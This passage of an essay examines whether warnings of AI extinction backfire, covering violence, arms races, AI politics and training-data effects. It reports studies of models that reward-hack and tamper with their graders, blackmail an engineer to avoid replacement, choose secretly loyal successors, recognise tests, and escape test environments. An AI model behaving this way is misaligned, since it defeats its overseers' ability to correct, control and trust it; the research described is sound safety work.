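Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. One of his readers objected that puppies have no connection with cancer, whereas Altman does influence how fast AI develops, so an attacker may imagine that killing him would delay AI or scare off his successors. The objection is fair, and Yudkowsky's own phrase "slightly later" allows for some delay. He has to answer that the political damage would outweigh the delay, but that is a prediction, and someone who trusted their own contrary prediction could still conclude that murder was justified.

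For this reason the prohibition on violence can't rest only on the claim that it doesn't work. Mowshowitz says that such violence would be immoral even if it worked, and Schell set the same kind of limit on what his infinite stakes could justify. The ordinary rules of self-defence also don't let anyone kill a person who poses no immediate threat because of a forecast that experts dispute, while that person could still be outvoted, sued or overruled. The rules are strict because people who feel certain that they must kill are often mistaken.

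Critics sometimes reply that Yudkowsky accepts force too, since he wants states to be willing to bomb a data centre that defies a treaty. He answers that lawful force is predictable and avoidable, because a government can escape the airstrike by not building the data centre, whereas nobody can work out how to avoid a stranger with a firebomb. One reader objected that states can be arbitrary too, and that people with no legal recourse should be expected to defend themselves. The distinction is therefore strongest where people can change the law, so anyone who fears violence has a reason to protect their ability to do so.

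The evidence on whether violence works mostly favours Yudkowsky. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns aimed to overthrow governments or win territory, so they are a loose guide to a dispute about technology. Some movements may also turn to violence because their cause is already harder to win.

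### How often such beliefs lead to violence

Defenders of the warnings rightly stress that almost nobody who fears extinction by AI has attacked anyone, but the rarity of attacks doesn't show that the belief is harmless. Suppose that one person in ten million would attack an AI executive in a given year, and that believing in imminent extinction makes this ten times as likely. Then a million believers would commit one attack a year, on average, and the other 999,999 would attack nobody. A single attack is consistent with that assumption, but also with the belief having no effect. To tell the difference, researchers would need many more cases or much larger groups to compare.

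Opposition to abortion offers a longer record. Many Americans believe that abortion kills millions of children, so they can make almost the same argument from self-defence. In 1994 Paul Hill, a former minister, shot dead a doctor and his escort outside a clinic in Florida. Hill had gone beyond the common belief by publicly defending the killing of abortion doctors and publishing a theory that private citizens should kill. He wanted to tell the jury that his killings were justified to save the unborn, but the judge refused to allow it. Anti-abortion attackers have killed at least eleven people in the United States since 1993. These killings are dreadful for people who work in clinics, but very few of the tens of millions who share the attackers' view of abortion have killed anyone.

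Groups that expect the end of the world also differ in whether they turn to violence. Jehovah's Witnesses expect God to destroy the present order soon, and they refuse military service. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that also expected an apocalypse, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Violence seems to depend more on what believers think they should do about the end than on whether they expect it. Warnings about AI therefore carry a risk that the Witnesses' doctrine doesn't, because they make humans responsible for preventing the catastrophe.

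Survey research suggests that the risk of violence also depends on the listener. Bettina Rottweiler and Paul Gill surveyed about 1,500 people in Germany and found that those more inclined to believe in conspiracies were more willing to support or use political violence. The connection was stronger among people with little self-control and weaker among those who felt bound to obey the law. The study measured what people said they would do, and it concerned belief in conspiracies rather than in extinction. Still, it suggests that a speaker can't judge the danger of a message by its effect on the average listener.

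After the attack on Altman's home, one commentator wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to such behaviour and had to stop, but did not say whether the idea was mistaken. Yudkowsky mocks the inference that superintelligence must be safe because, if it were not, somebody might argue for violence. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it would leave everyone exposed in order to remove one motive for violence from a few people, some of whom would find another.

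Speakers can still avoid making some of the claims an attacker would use to justify violence. Mowshowitz urges people who fear AI to stop calling its developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think it accurate. He does not object to "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", because it states a cause and an effect without calling anyone a killer. This advice is in tension with Swyngedouw's complaint that apocalyptic talk names no opponents, since a campaign that never says who is responsible will struggle to change what they do. A campaigner can satisfy both by naming the company, the decision and the law that would forbid it, without attacking the executive's character or publishing their home address.

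## Whether warnings help bring about what they warn of

A prediction about people can change what they do. If depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they may all rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. That prediction is self-fulfilling, because people's belief in it makes it come true. A warning is meant to be self-defeating. In Dupuy's parable, the carpenter believes Noah's warning and builds an ark in the hope of making it false. The same prediction can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on how people respond. The prediction about the bank could instead prompt a regulator to prevent the run by guaranteeing the deposits.

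Some critics accept the speaker's goal of preventing catastrophe but argue that warning of it makes it more likely.

### When a false alarm is dangerous

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) argues that "false alarms to catastrophic risks can themselves be catastrophic." He gives three examples. American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. George W. Bush justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Great powers refuse to promise that they won't use nuclear weapons first, partly to keep those weapons available against other supposed existential threats, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

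Of these, only the missile gap resembles a self-fulfilling warning. The Soviet Union had a handful of long-range missiles when Americans began to panic. The United States built about a thousand, the Soviet Union responded with its own build-up, and by the early 1970s it did have more land-based missiles than the Americans. It had other reasons to build them, including its humiliation over Cuba in 1962. The alarm over Iraq led to a different disaster from the one Bush had warned of.

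All three examples involve a human enemy, and people who fear an enemy tend to arm or strike first. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Émile Torres answered Pinker with the example of the ozone layer, where the threat came from chemicals and alarm led to a treaty. Torres also pointed to the people who raised the alarm about Nazi Germany in the 1930s, whom governments ignored with disastrous results. Torres was then defending the study of existential risk but has since become one of its fiercest critics.

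Torres added that Bush's claims were politically motivated, unlike the "clinical" warnings of scholars. This distinction is fair to the scholars, but a politician can still use a clinical warning to start a war.

Pinker considers fatalism the greatest danger, because people who decide that humanity is "screwed" may stop trying to save it. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love." People can agree with that without giving up, and Torres replied that fear can also motivate people. Torres also traced the word "screwed" to a review of a book about nuclear weapons. The reviewer meant that somebody would probably use such a weapon again, not that humanity would end.

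Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who admires Pinker's book, agrees in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now* that hope is a useful attitude, but sees a "gap between the usefulness of a view and its probable truth". People who think disaster is likely can't become hopeful just because hope would make them more effective.

### Building it because it is dangerous

Anyone who warns that AI could end humanity has to say how powerful it could become, and some listeners may decide to build it. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the part about DeepMind is well documented. Its founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's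 institute ran.

OpenAI's founders said much the same about their motives. In 2014 Elon Musk read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December.

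In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The company later said it expected AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, and wasn't confident that this would go well. It argued that safety researchers needed to work on the most powerful models, so somebody who cared about safety had to build them. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training such models, and launched his own AI company, xAI.

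Fear of AI therefore helped to create several of the companies now building it. What would have happened without them is much less clear. Neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests by 2012, and in 2017 Google researchers working mainly on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had ordinary commercial reasons to continue. But Google was reluctant to release a capable chatbot it already had, and it rushed out a rival only after OpenAI's ChatGPT became hugely popular. Without OpenAI, the public race might have begun a few years later.

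Those years might have been valuable for safety research, but people funded much of that research because of the same fears. Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on human judgments, partly because they worried about controlling them. OpenAI then used the method to make ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract millions of users. This history suggests to me that the warnings made the race start earlier but did not create the technology, though that would be hard to prove.

 

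A person who believes AI is dangerous has a reason to build it only if they also believe that somebody will build it anyway and that it matters who does. The people who made the first nuclear weapons held similar beliefs, and Aaronson notes that their reasons seemed "morally impeccable" at the time.

Staying silent about AI's dangers might have helped in 2010, when few investors had heard of artificial general intelligence, but it would achieve little now that people see AI's power every day in the companies' products. The wording of warnings can still make a difference. "This will be the most powerful technology in history, so it must be in the right hands" sounds like encouragement to build it for anyone who trusts themselves with it. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" leaves no role for a responsible builder, although only people who believe it can honestly say it.

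### The prize and the race

Talk of AI's power can also set countries and companies against each other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, examined the risks of both an actual AI race and describing AI development as a race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely.

A game with invented numbers shows how talk could start a race. Two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to race. If both are careful, each gets 10 points, and if both race, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 8 and the careful one gets nothing. A government that is 80% sure its rival will be careful can expect 8 points from being careful and 7.2 from racing, so it chooses to be careful. If alarming speeches reduce its confidence to 60%, it can expect 6 points from being careful and 6.4 from racing. Both countries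 may then race, although each would prefer that both be careful.

If both governments come to believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, the reward for racing alone rises from 8 points to 12. Racing is then the better choice no matter how much they trust each other, and only an agreement they can enforce will stop them. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that the promise of such a decisive advantage is what drives the race.

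But if both governments believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, and that the winner of the race would die along with everyone else, caution becomes more attractive than racing. The same warning can therefore start or stop a race, depending on whether its audience is more impressed by AI's power or by the difficulty of controlling it.

Since 2018, many influential Americans have stressed the power of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes Marc Andreessen, who opposes AI safety regulation, as saying that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.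 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI, and Aschenbrenner made a similar case on national security grounds.

Andreessen talks of a race but rejects warnings of extinction, so people who warn of extinction aren't responsible for all the talk of a race. Talk didn't create all the rivalry, either. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged that it reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. Companies also compete for customers. Futures Garden's *The AI Race* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

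People can also be wrong about being in a race. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* points out that fear of a German bomb helped to launch the Manhattan Project, but the Nazis had decided against a comparable effort. The scientists who urged the Americans on couldn't have known that, and if Germany had been trying and they had assumed it wasn't, Hitler might have got the bomb first. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepts that some sprints for new weapons are justified. It recommends gathering as much intelligence as possible about rivals' abilities and intentions, and assessing it soberly.

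If people who fear extinction fell silent, governments would still hear from others about what they could gain by winning the AI race. It would be better for those people to avoid promising a decisive victory and to explain why winning might not bring control. They also need to offer governments an alternative to racing, which is difficult. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits this technology badly, and suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

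### What models learn from stories about AI

A warning about AI may also end up in the text that companies use to train AI. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, they teach it to behave as a helpful assistant. If much of the pretraining text describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power, a model in the role of an AI might produce the behaviour that usually follows in such texts.

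AI researcher Alex Turner drew attention to this possibility in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. "Misalignment" means an AI pursuing something other than what its developers intended. Turner thought it would be a "dark irony" if people's fear of evil AI helped to produce it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* suggests that role-play could explain the effect, since models complete text by matching it to patterns in their training data.

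Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had published a preliminary test that January, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated documents saying that the company's model Claude often cheats, meaning that it gets high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of a task. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. Further training on them raised the cheating rate of the largest model in the main series from 4.7% to 9.1% of test tasks. Training instead on documents saying that Claude never cheats lowered the rate to 3.5%. Realistic post-training removed most of the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, but some weaker effects remained.

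The most direct experiment on AI discourse came a year later. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the training text was generated articles, stories and research papers, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

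They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to choose between making its successor loyal to its developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

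| Text about AI in the training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect, and only on questions resembling the added text. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the rise to 51% may partly reflect a weaker preference either way. Removing text had a larger effect, but the filter took out most discussion of AI, including neutral and favourable material, so the improvement can't be attributed to the absence of apocalyptic text. The good examples had a much larger effect than either.

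Post-training didn't erase the benefit of the good examples. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model given bad examples throughout its training also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, in some versions that received the bad examples only late in training, the increase in misalignment remained.

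Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and the cost of training prevented them from repeating each run to see how much the results varied by chance. Anthropic has tested larger models in more realistic situations. In one, a model acting as a company's assistant learns that it will be replaced and has the chance to blackmail an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through further training.

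Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The technical post says more cautiously that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues added good text but never removed the bad, so they didn't test that explanation. Good text could correct the behaviour even if bad text hadn't caused it.

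### Who should change the text

Some people have concluded that researchers should publish less about how AI might cause harm. *Consider keeping your threat models private* argues that describing these harms on the public internet could make AI more likely to cause them. Turner disagrees, and added a notice to his post: "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He doubts that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of words of training data.

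The experiment by Tice and colleagues supports him. In pretraining alone, they added about five billion tokens of bad examples, roughly as much text as 50,000 novels, and this raised misalignment by six percentage points on one set of questions. A single essay or open letter is negligible by comparison, and silence now wouldn't remove decades of films and novels about murderous robots from the training data.

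The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, makes the same point in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It also argues that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does, and will matter more in future. Tice and colleagues later found lasting effects from pretraining, which is evidence against dismissing it, although their post-training was simpler than what leading companies use. The AI Futures Project is more persuasive about the remedy. If a superintelligence's behaviour depended on odd details of its training text, it says, we would be like passengers in a self-driving car whose destination was set by everything ever written, "begging people never to write anything about Death Valley."

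Companies can filter their training data without asking anyone to stop issuing warnings, but these results suggest that adding good examples works better than filtering. A model trained without any text about AI in difficult situations may not recognise one. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. A company could therefore keep the warnings in its training data and add text showing how an AI should respond to the dangers they describe.

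It isn't clear how early companies need to do this. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples near the end of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short moral reflections in the voice of a well-behaved assistant. In their larger model, adding the reflections from the start reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than adding them only at the end. They didn't test warnings about AI, but if their result holds more widely, companies may have to plan for this before training starts.

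Filtering is more useful for text that gives a model practical help. A detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might help the model work out when they are watching, and it could learn this from far less text than it takes to change its general behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest removing such material from training data. Researchers who publish these details could label them so that companies can find them, and may sometimes have good reason to share them only with the people who need them. These precautions would not restrict public warnings that AI might kill people.

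## How the argument is used in AI politics

Few politicians try to stop people from warning about AI, but many tell voters to ignore the warnings. In 2023 the complaint about talk of extinction came mostly from critics of the industry, who thought such talk was protecting companies from regulation. By 2025 the American government was also complaining about it, because officials thought it was leading to regulation.

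### Brussels and Paris

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She praised the voluntary rules that large American companies had accepted and proposed an expert panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, treats the speech as a victory for AI companies. Kayser-Bril points out that a European Commission document from 2021 and a US document from 2016 had listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. Talk of extinction came while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies with rules on discrimination and other documented harms. He says von der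 Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act "a few months later".

The dates don't fit that story well. In December 2023 the Parliament and the member governments agreed on an Act that kept its rules on hiring, credit and policing and added duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission proposed delaying and loosening the Act only in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and justified this as a way to help European companies compete.

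Vice-President J. D. Vance made the opposite complaint at the Paris summit in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and he warned Europeans that heavy regulation could kill the industry. He also said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration. The declaration was mostly about access to AI and its sustainability, and the British government complained that it said too little about national security, so the refusals are little evidence of either government's view of extinction risk.

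### "Appropriate fear"

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark recalled seeing shapes in a dark bedroom as a child and turning on the light to find only a pile of clothes. Clark said that when people turn on the light now, they find that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted the public to press AI companies to share what they know.

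David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. He blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark hadn't proposed a bill in his speech, but Anthropic had endorsed the catastrophic-risk law that California's governor had signed two weeks earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, and that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties.

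That exemption is a good but incomplete reply to the charge about start-ups, since a small company may hope to become a large one. Sacks had more success with the White House than with California. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's took effect in January.

That month Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on the podcast *No Priors* that respected people had "done a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. He said such pessimism scared people out of investing in work that would make AI safer. He also objected to AI companies asking governments for more regulation, calling their intentions "deeply conflicted".

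Huang's claim about investment contradicts Gary Marcus's view that warnings bring the companies more money. Neither man has shown what investors would have done without the warnings, but Nvidia's sales were at record levels when Huang spoke. Huang also had his own interests, since Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to China and Trump had agreed the month before to allow some of those sales. Amodei compared the policy, alarmingly, to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

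### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

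Coxon argued that the two companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He didn't accuse either company of faking that work. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify pressing on.

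Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can check. The admission about the plan is more useful evidence because it concerns work Hubinger was in charge of.

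Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's post passed 115 million in about a day. Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's audience was already angry about data centres. Polls by Gallup and by the *Economist* and YouGov found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict construction that summer.

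Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 115 million views don't make Coxon any more or less credible than Sharma.

Politicians reacted within two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually opposes AI regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told Parliament that AI posed "risks to national security". The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced it as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also outlaw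 systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the precursor traits are defined so broadly that the ban would cover existing products. This criticism is more useful than a charge of "fearmongering" because Sanders could answer it by rewriting a definition. The bill had not become law by early December.

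### The charge that it was orchestrated

Parker Thayer, a researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center, found that many of the people who shared Coxon's post in its first minutes were known for warning about extinction. He called the post the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk agreed, writing that somebody had long prepared the ground for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)".

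Thayer based the charge partly on money. Ough (2026) explains in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Thayer traced many of the "doomers" to the same funding networks as the AI companies. One is Coefficient Giving, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and another is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn partly funds. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that Coxon had come forward just as Sanders was preparing his bill.

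Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, examined Coxon's past in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He reports that Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021, before he worked on large language models. In 2022 Coxon apparently won a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, though Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip". Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a long-time believer who joined the companies to change them and timed his exit for effect, but he accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

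If Goertzel is right, Coxon already expected the danger, so people should stop describing him as a programmer who was frightened by what he saw at work. His warning would also be less independent of earlier ones. But a scholarship doesn't show that anyone directed him four years later, and people who agree with a post can share it quickly without a plan. The alleged aim is also odd, because Moskovitz and Tallinn would lose money if Congress banned what Anthropic is trying to build.

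People who fear that AI will cause extinction do campaign, but a carefully planned campaign can still be honest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley that April where people who normally made videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to warn that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Trade unions and cancer charities also train their supporters. The training would be a reason to distrust the campaign if the organisers had hidden who was paying or had taught people to say things they didn't believe.

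Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer who co-founded the computer company Oxide, made a better criticism without alleging any plot. Willison (2026) quotes his essay "The contagion of fear", in which Cantrill admits that he once needlessly panicked less technical friends. Cantrill argues that experts must be "maximally" careful when they raise an alarm, because the public trusts them and can't check their claims. Coxon had mentioned "extinction-level bioweapons" without elaborating, though he is no expert on biology. The criticism is fair, and a speaker can meet it by citing someone with that expertise. It doesn't affect Coxon's claims about pressure inside the companies or about models that recognise when researchers are testing them, because he had seen both himself.

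### From "pace the frontier" to "regulatory capture"

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies, including his own, to strengthen their models more slowly. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman agreed the same day, and Demis Hassabis also backed the call. The four biggest laboratories, which "rarely agree on anything", endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

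*'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes a post by Musk that consisted of the three words in its title. Earlier the same week, Musk had called the alarm a "psy op" (psychological operation). The two posts don't strictly contradict each other, since somebody can run a cynical campaign for a sensible policy. But either Musk changed his view of the danger within days, or anyone who took "psy op" to mean that there was nothing to worry about had misread him.

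Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The chief executives' statements were not binding, so Trump had little to veto. A company that slowed down alone could still expect its competitors to overtake it.

In November Amodei proposed laws to deal with this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

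Sacks had used the same phrase thirteen months earlier against a company that supported a disclosure law. The new plan would let officials stop Anthropic from training a model, which would be an odd thing for a company to want if it sought only an advantage. But Sacks's suspicion has some basis. A waiting period for every leading laboratory would protect whoever was ahead from a sudden challenge. Whether it did would depend on details such as who had to wait and who appointed the evaluators, which critics can examine without guessing at Amodei's motives.

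### The argument from interest

Vance, Huang, Sacks and Kayser-Bril want different policies but make the same argument. Its premises are that AI companies gain when the public fears extinction, and that people who gain from a claim tend to make it whether or not it is true. The stronger conclusion is that the companies' warnings are insincere, and the weaker one is that listeners should discount them.

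AI companies might gain from apocalyptic talk in two ways. Investors may pay more for a product that sounds all-powerful, which matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because both were preparing to sell shares to the public in September. Fear may also bring rules that are too expensive for small competitors. Marc Andreessen made the second point in 2023 with the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition on principle, and bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal drink. Andreessen cast the chief executives of AI companies as bootleggers. His comparison also includes sincere believers, so it supports the claim that companies benefit from the fear better than the claim that the fear is insincere.

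The companies' lobbying doesn't fit neatly with the theory that they use fear to obtain strict rules. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI, but TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also opposed the 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, which Musk supported. Another explanation, which Kayser-Bril might favor, is that OpenAI wanted talk of distant risks to take the place of rules. That explains its EU lobbying better than its opposition to the California bill, because the bill addressed those distant risks.

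Kayser-Bril himself supplies some evidence against the first premise. He calls the AI companies' strategy "radically new" because tobacco companies disputed the evidence of harm and the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. If most companies that sell dangerous products profit by denying the danger, admitting it is probably a risky way to make money. One risk is that a government might believe Hubinger and shut Anthropic down.

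An example with invented numbers shows how much to discount a warning from someone who gains by giving it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and that a chief executive would warn of it 90% of the time if it were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings help sales. The executive's warning should raise your estimate only to about 14%. A researcher with nothing to gain might warn 60% of the time if the danger were serious and 15% if it weren't, so the researcher's warning should raise your estimate to about 31%. If the executive were equally likely to warn either way, the warning should leave your estimate at 10%. Even then, it wouldn't be evidence that we are safe.

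So it matters whether people with little to gain say the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and has put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still owns some in OpenAI.

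None of these people is completely disinterested. Warnings can bring fame, grants and book sales, and Coxon hopes to go on explaining AI's future to the public. They have also read the same books and talked to one another, so three of their warnings are weaker evidence than three from people who reached their views independently. But the theory that alarm is a sales technique can't explain why someone would give up shares to raise it.

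The argument from interest also applies to people who dismiss the danger. Huang's company sold the chips, and Andreessen invests in AI. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the White House gave him ethics waivers that let him keep some of his investments while advising on technology.

Some of the dismissal is also organised. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identified more than 80 people on X whom a marketing firm, Urban Legend, had probably paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Few of their posts mentioned payment. One post that did mention it named Build American AI, a political group connected to Andreessen and to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had been calling for a slowdown. The evidence of payment is indirect. Philip Dowdell,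 who wrote the Model Republic article, inferred it from the tracking addresses in the links, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Payment also wouldn't show that the promoted articles were wrong.

Anyone who discounts what Amodei says because he owns shares in Anthropic should therefore discount what Andreessen says by a similar amount because of his investments. A legislator who discounts both can still rely on what outsiders can check, such as whether models get out of their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted that summer that their models had done so. The admissions were embarrassing, and both companies paused some of their testing as a result.

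### Reform without the extinction frame

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They think AI will transform society and that present institutions aren't ready for it, so they reject both Sacks's confidence and the forecasts of superintelligence. In their 2023 essay, Narayanan, Lazar and Howard had refused to make extinction a global priority. In the new paper, Narayanan and his co-authors take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace of change.

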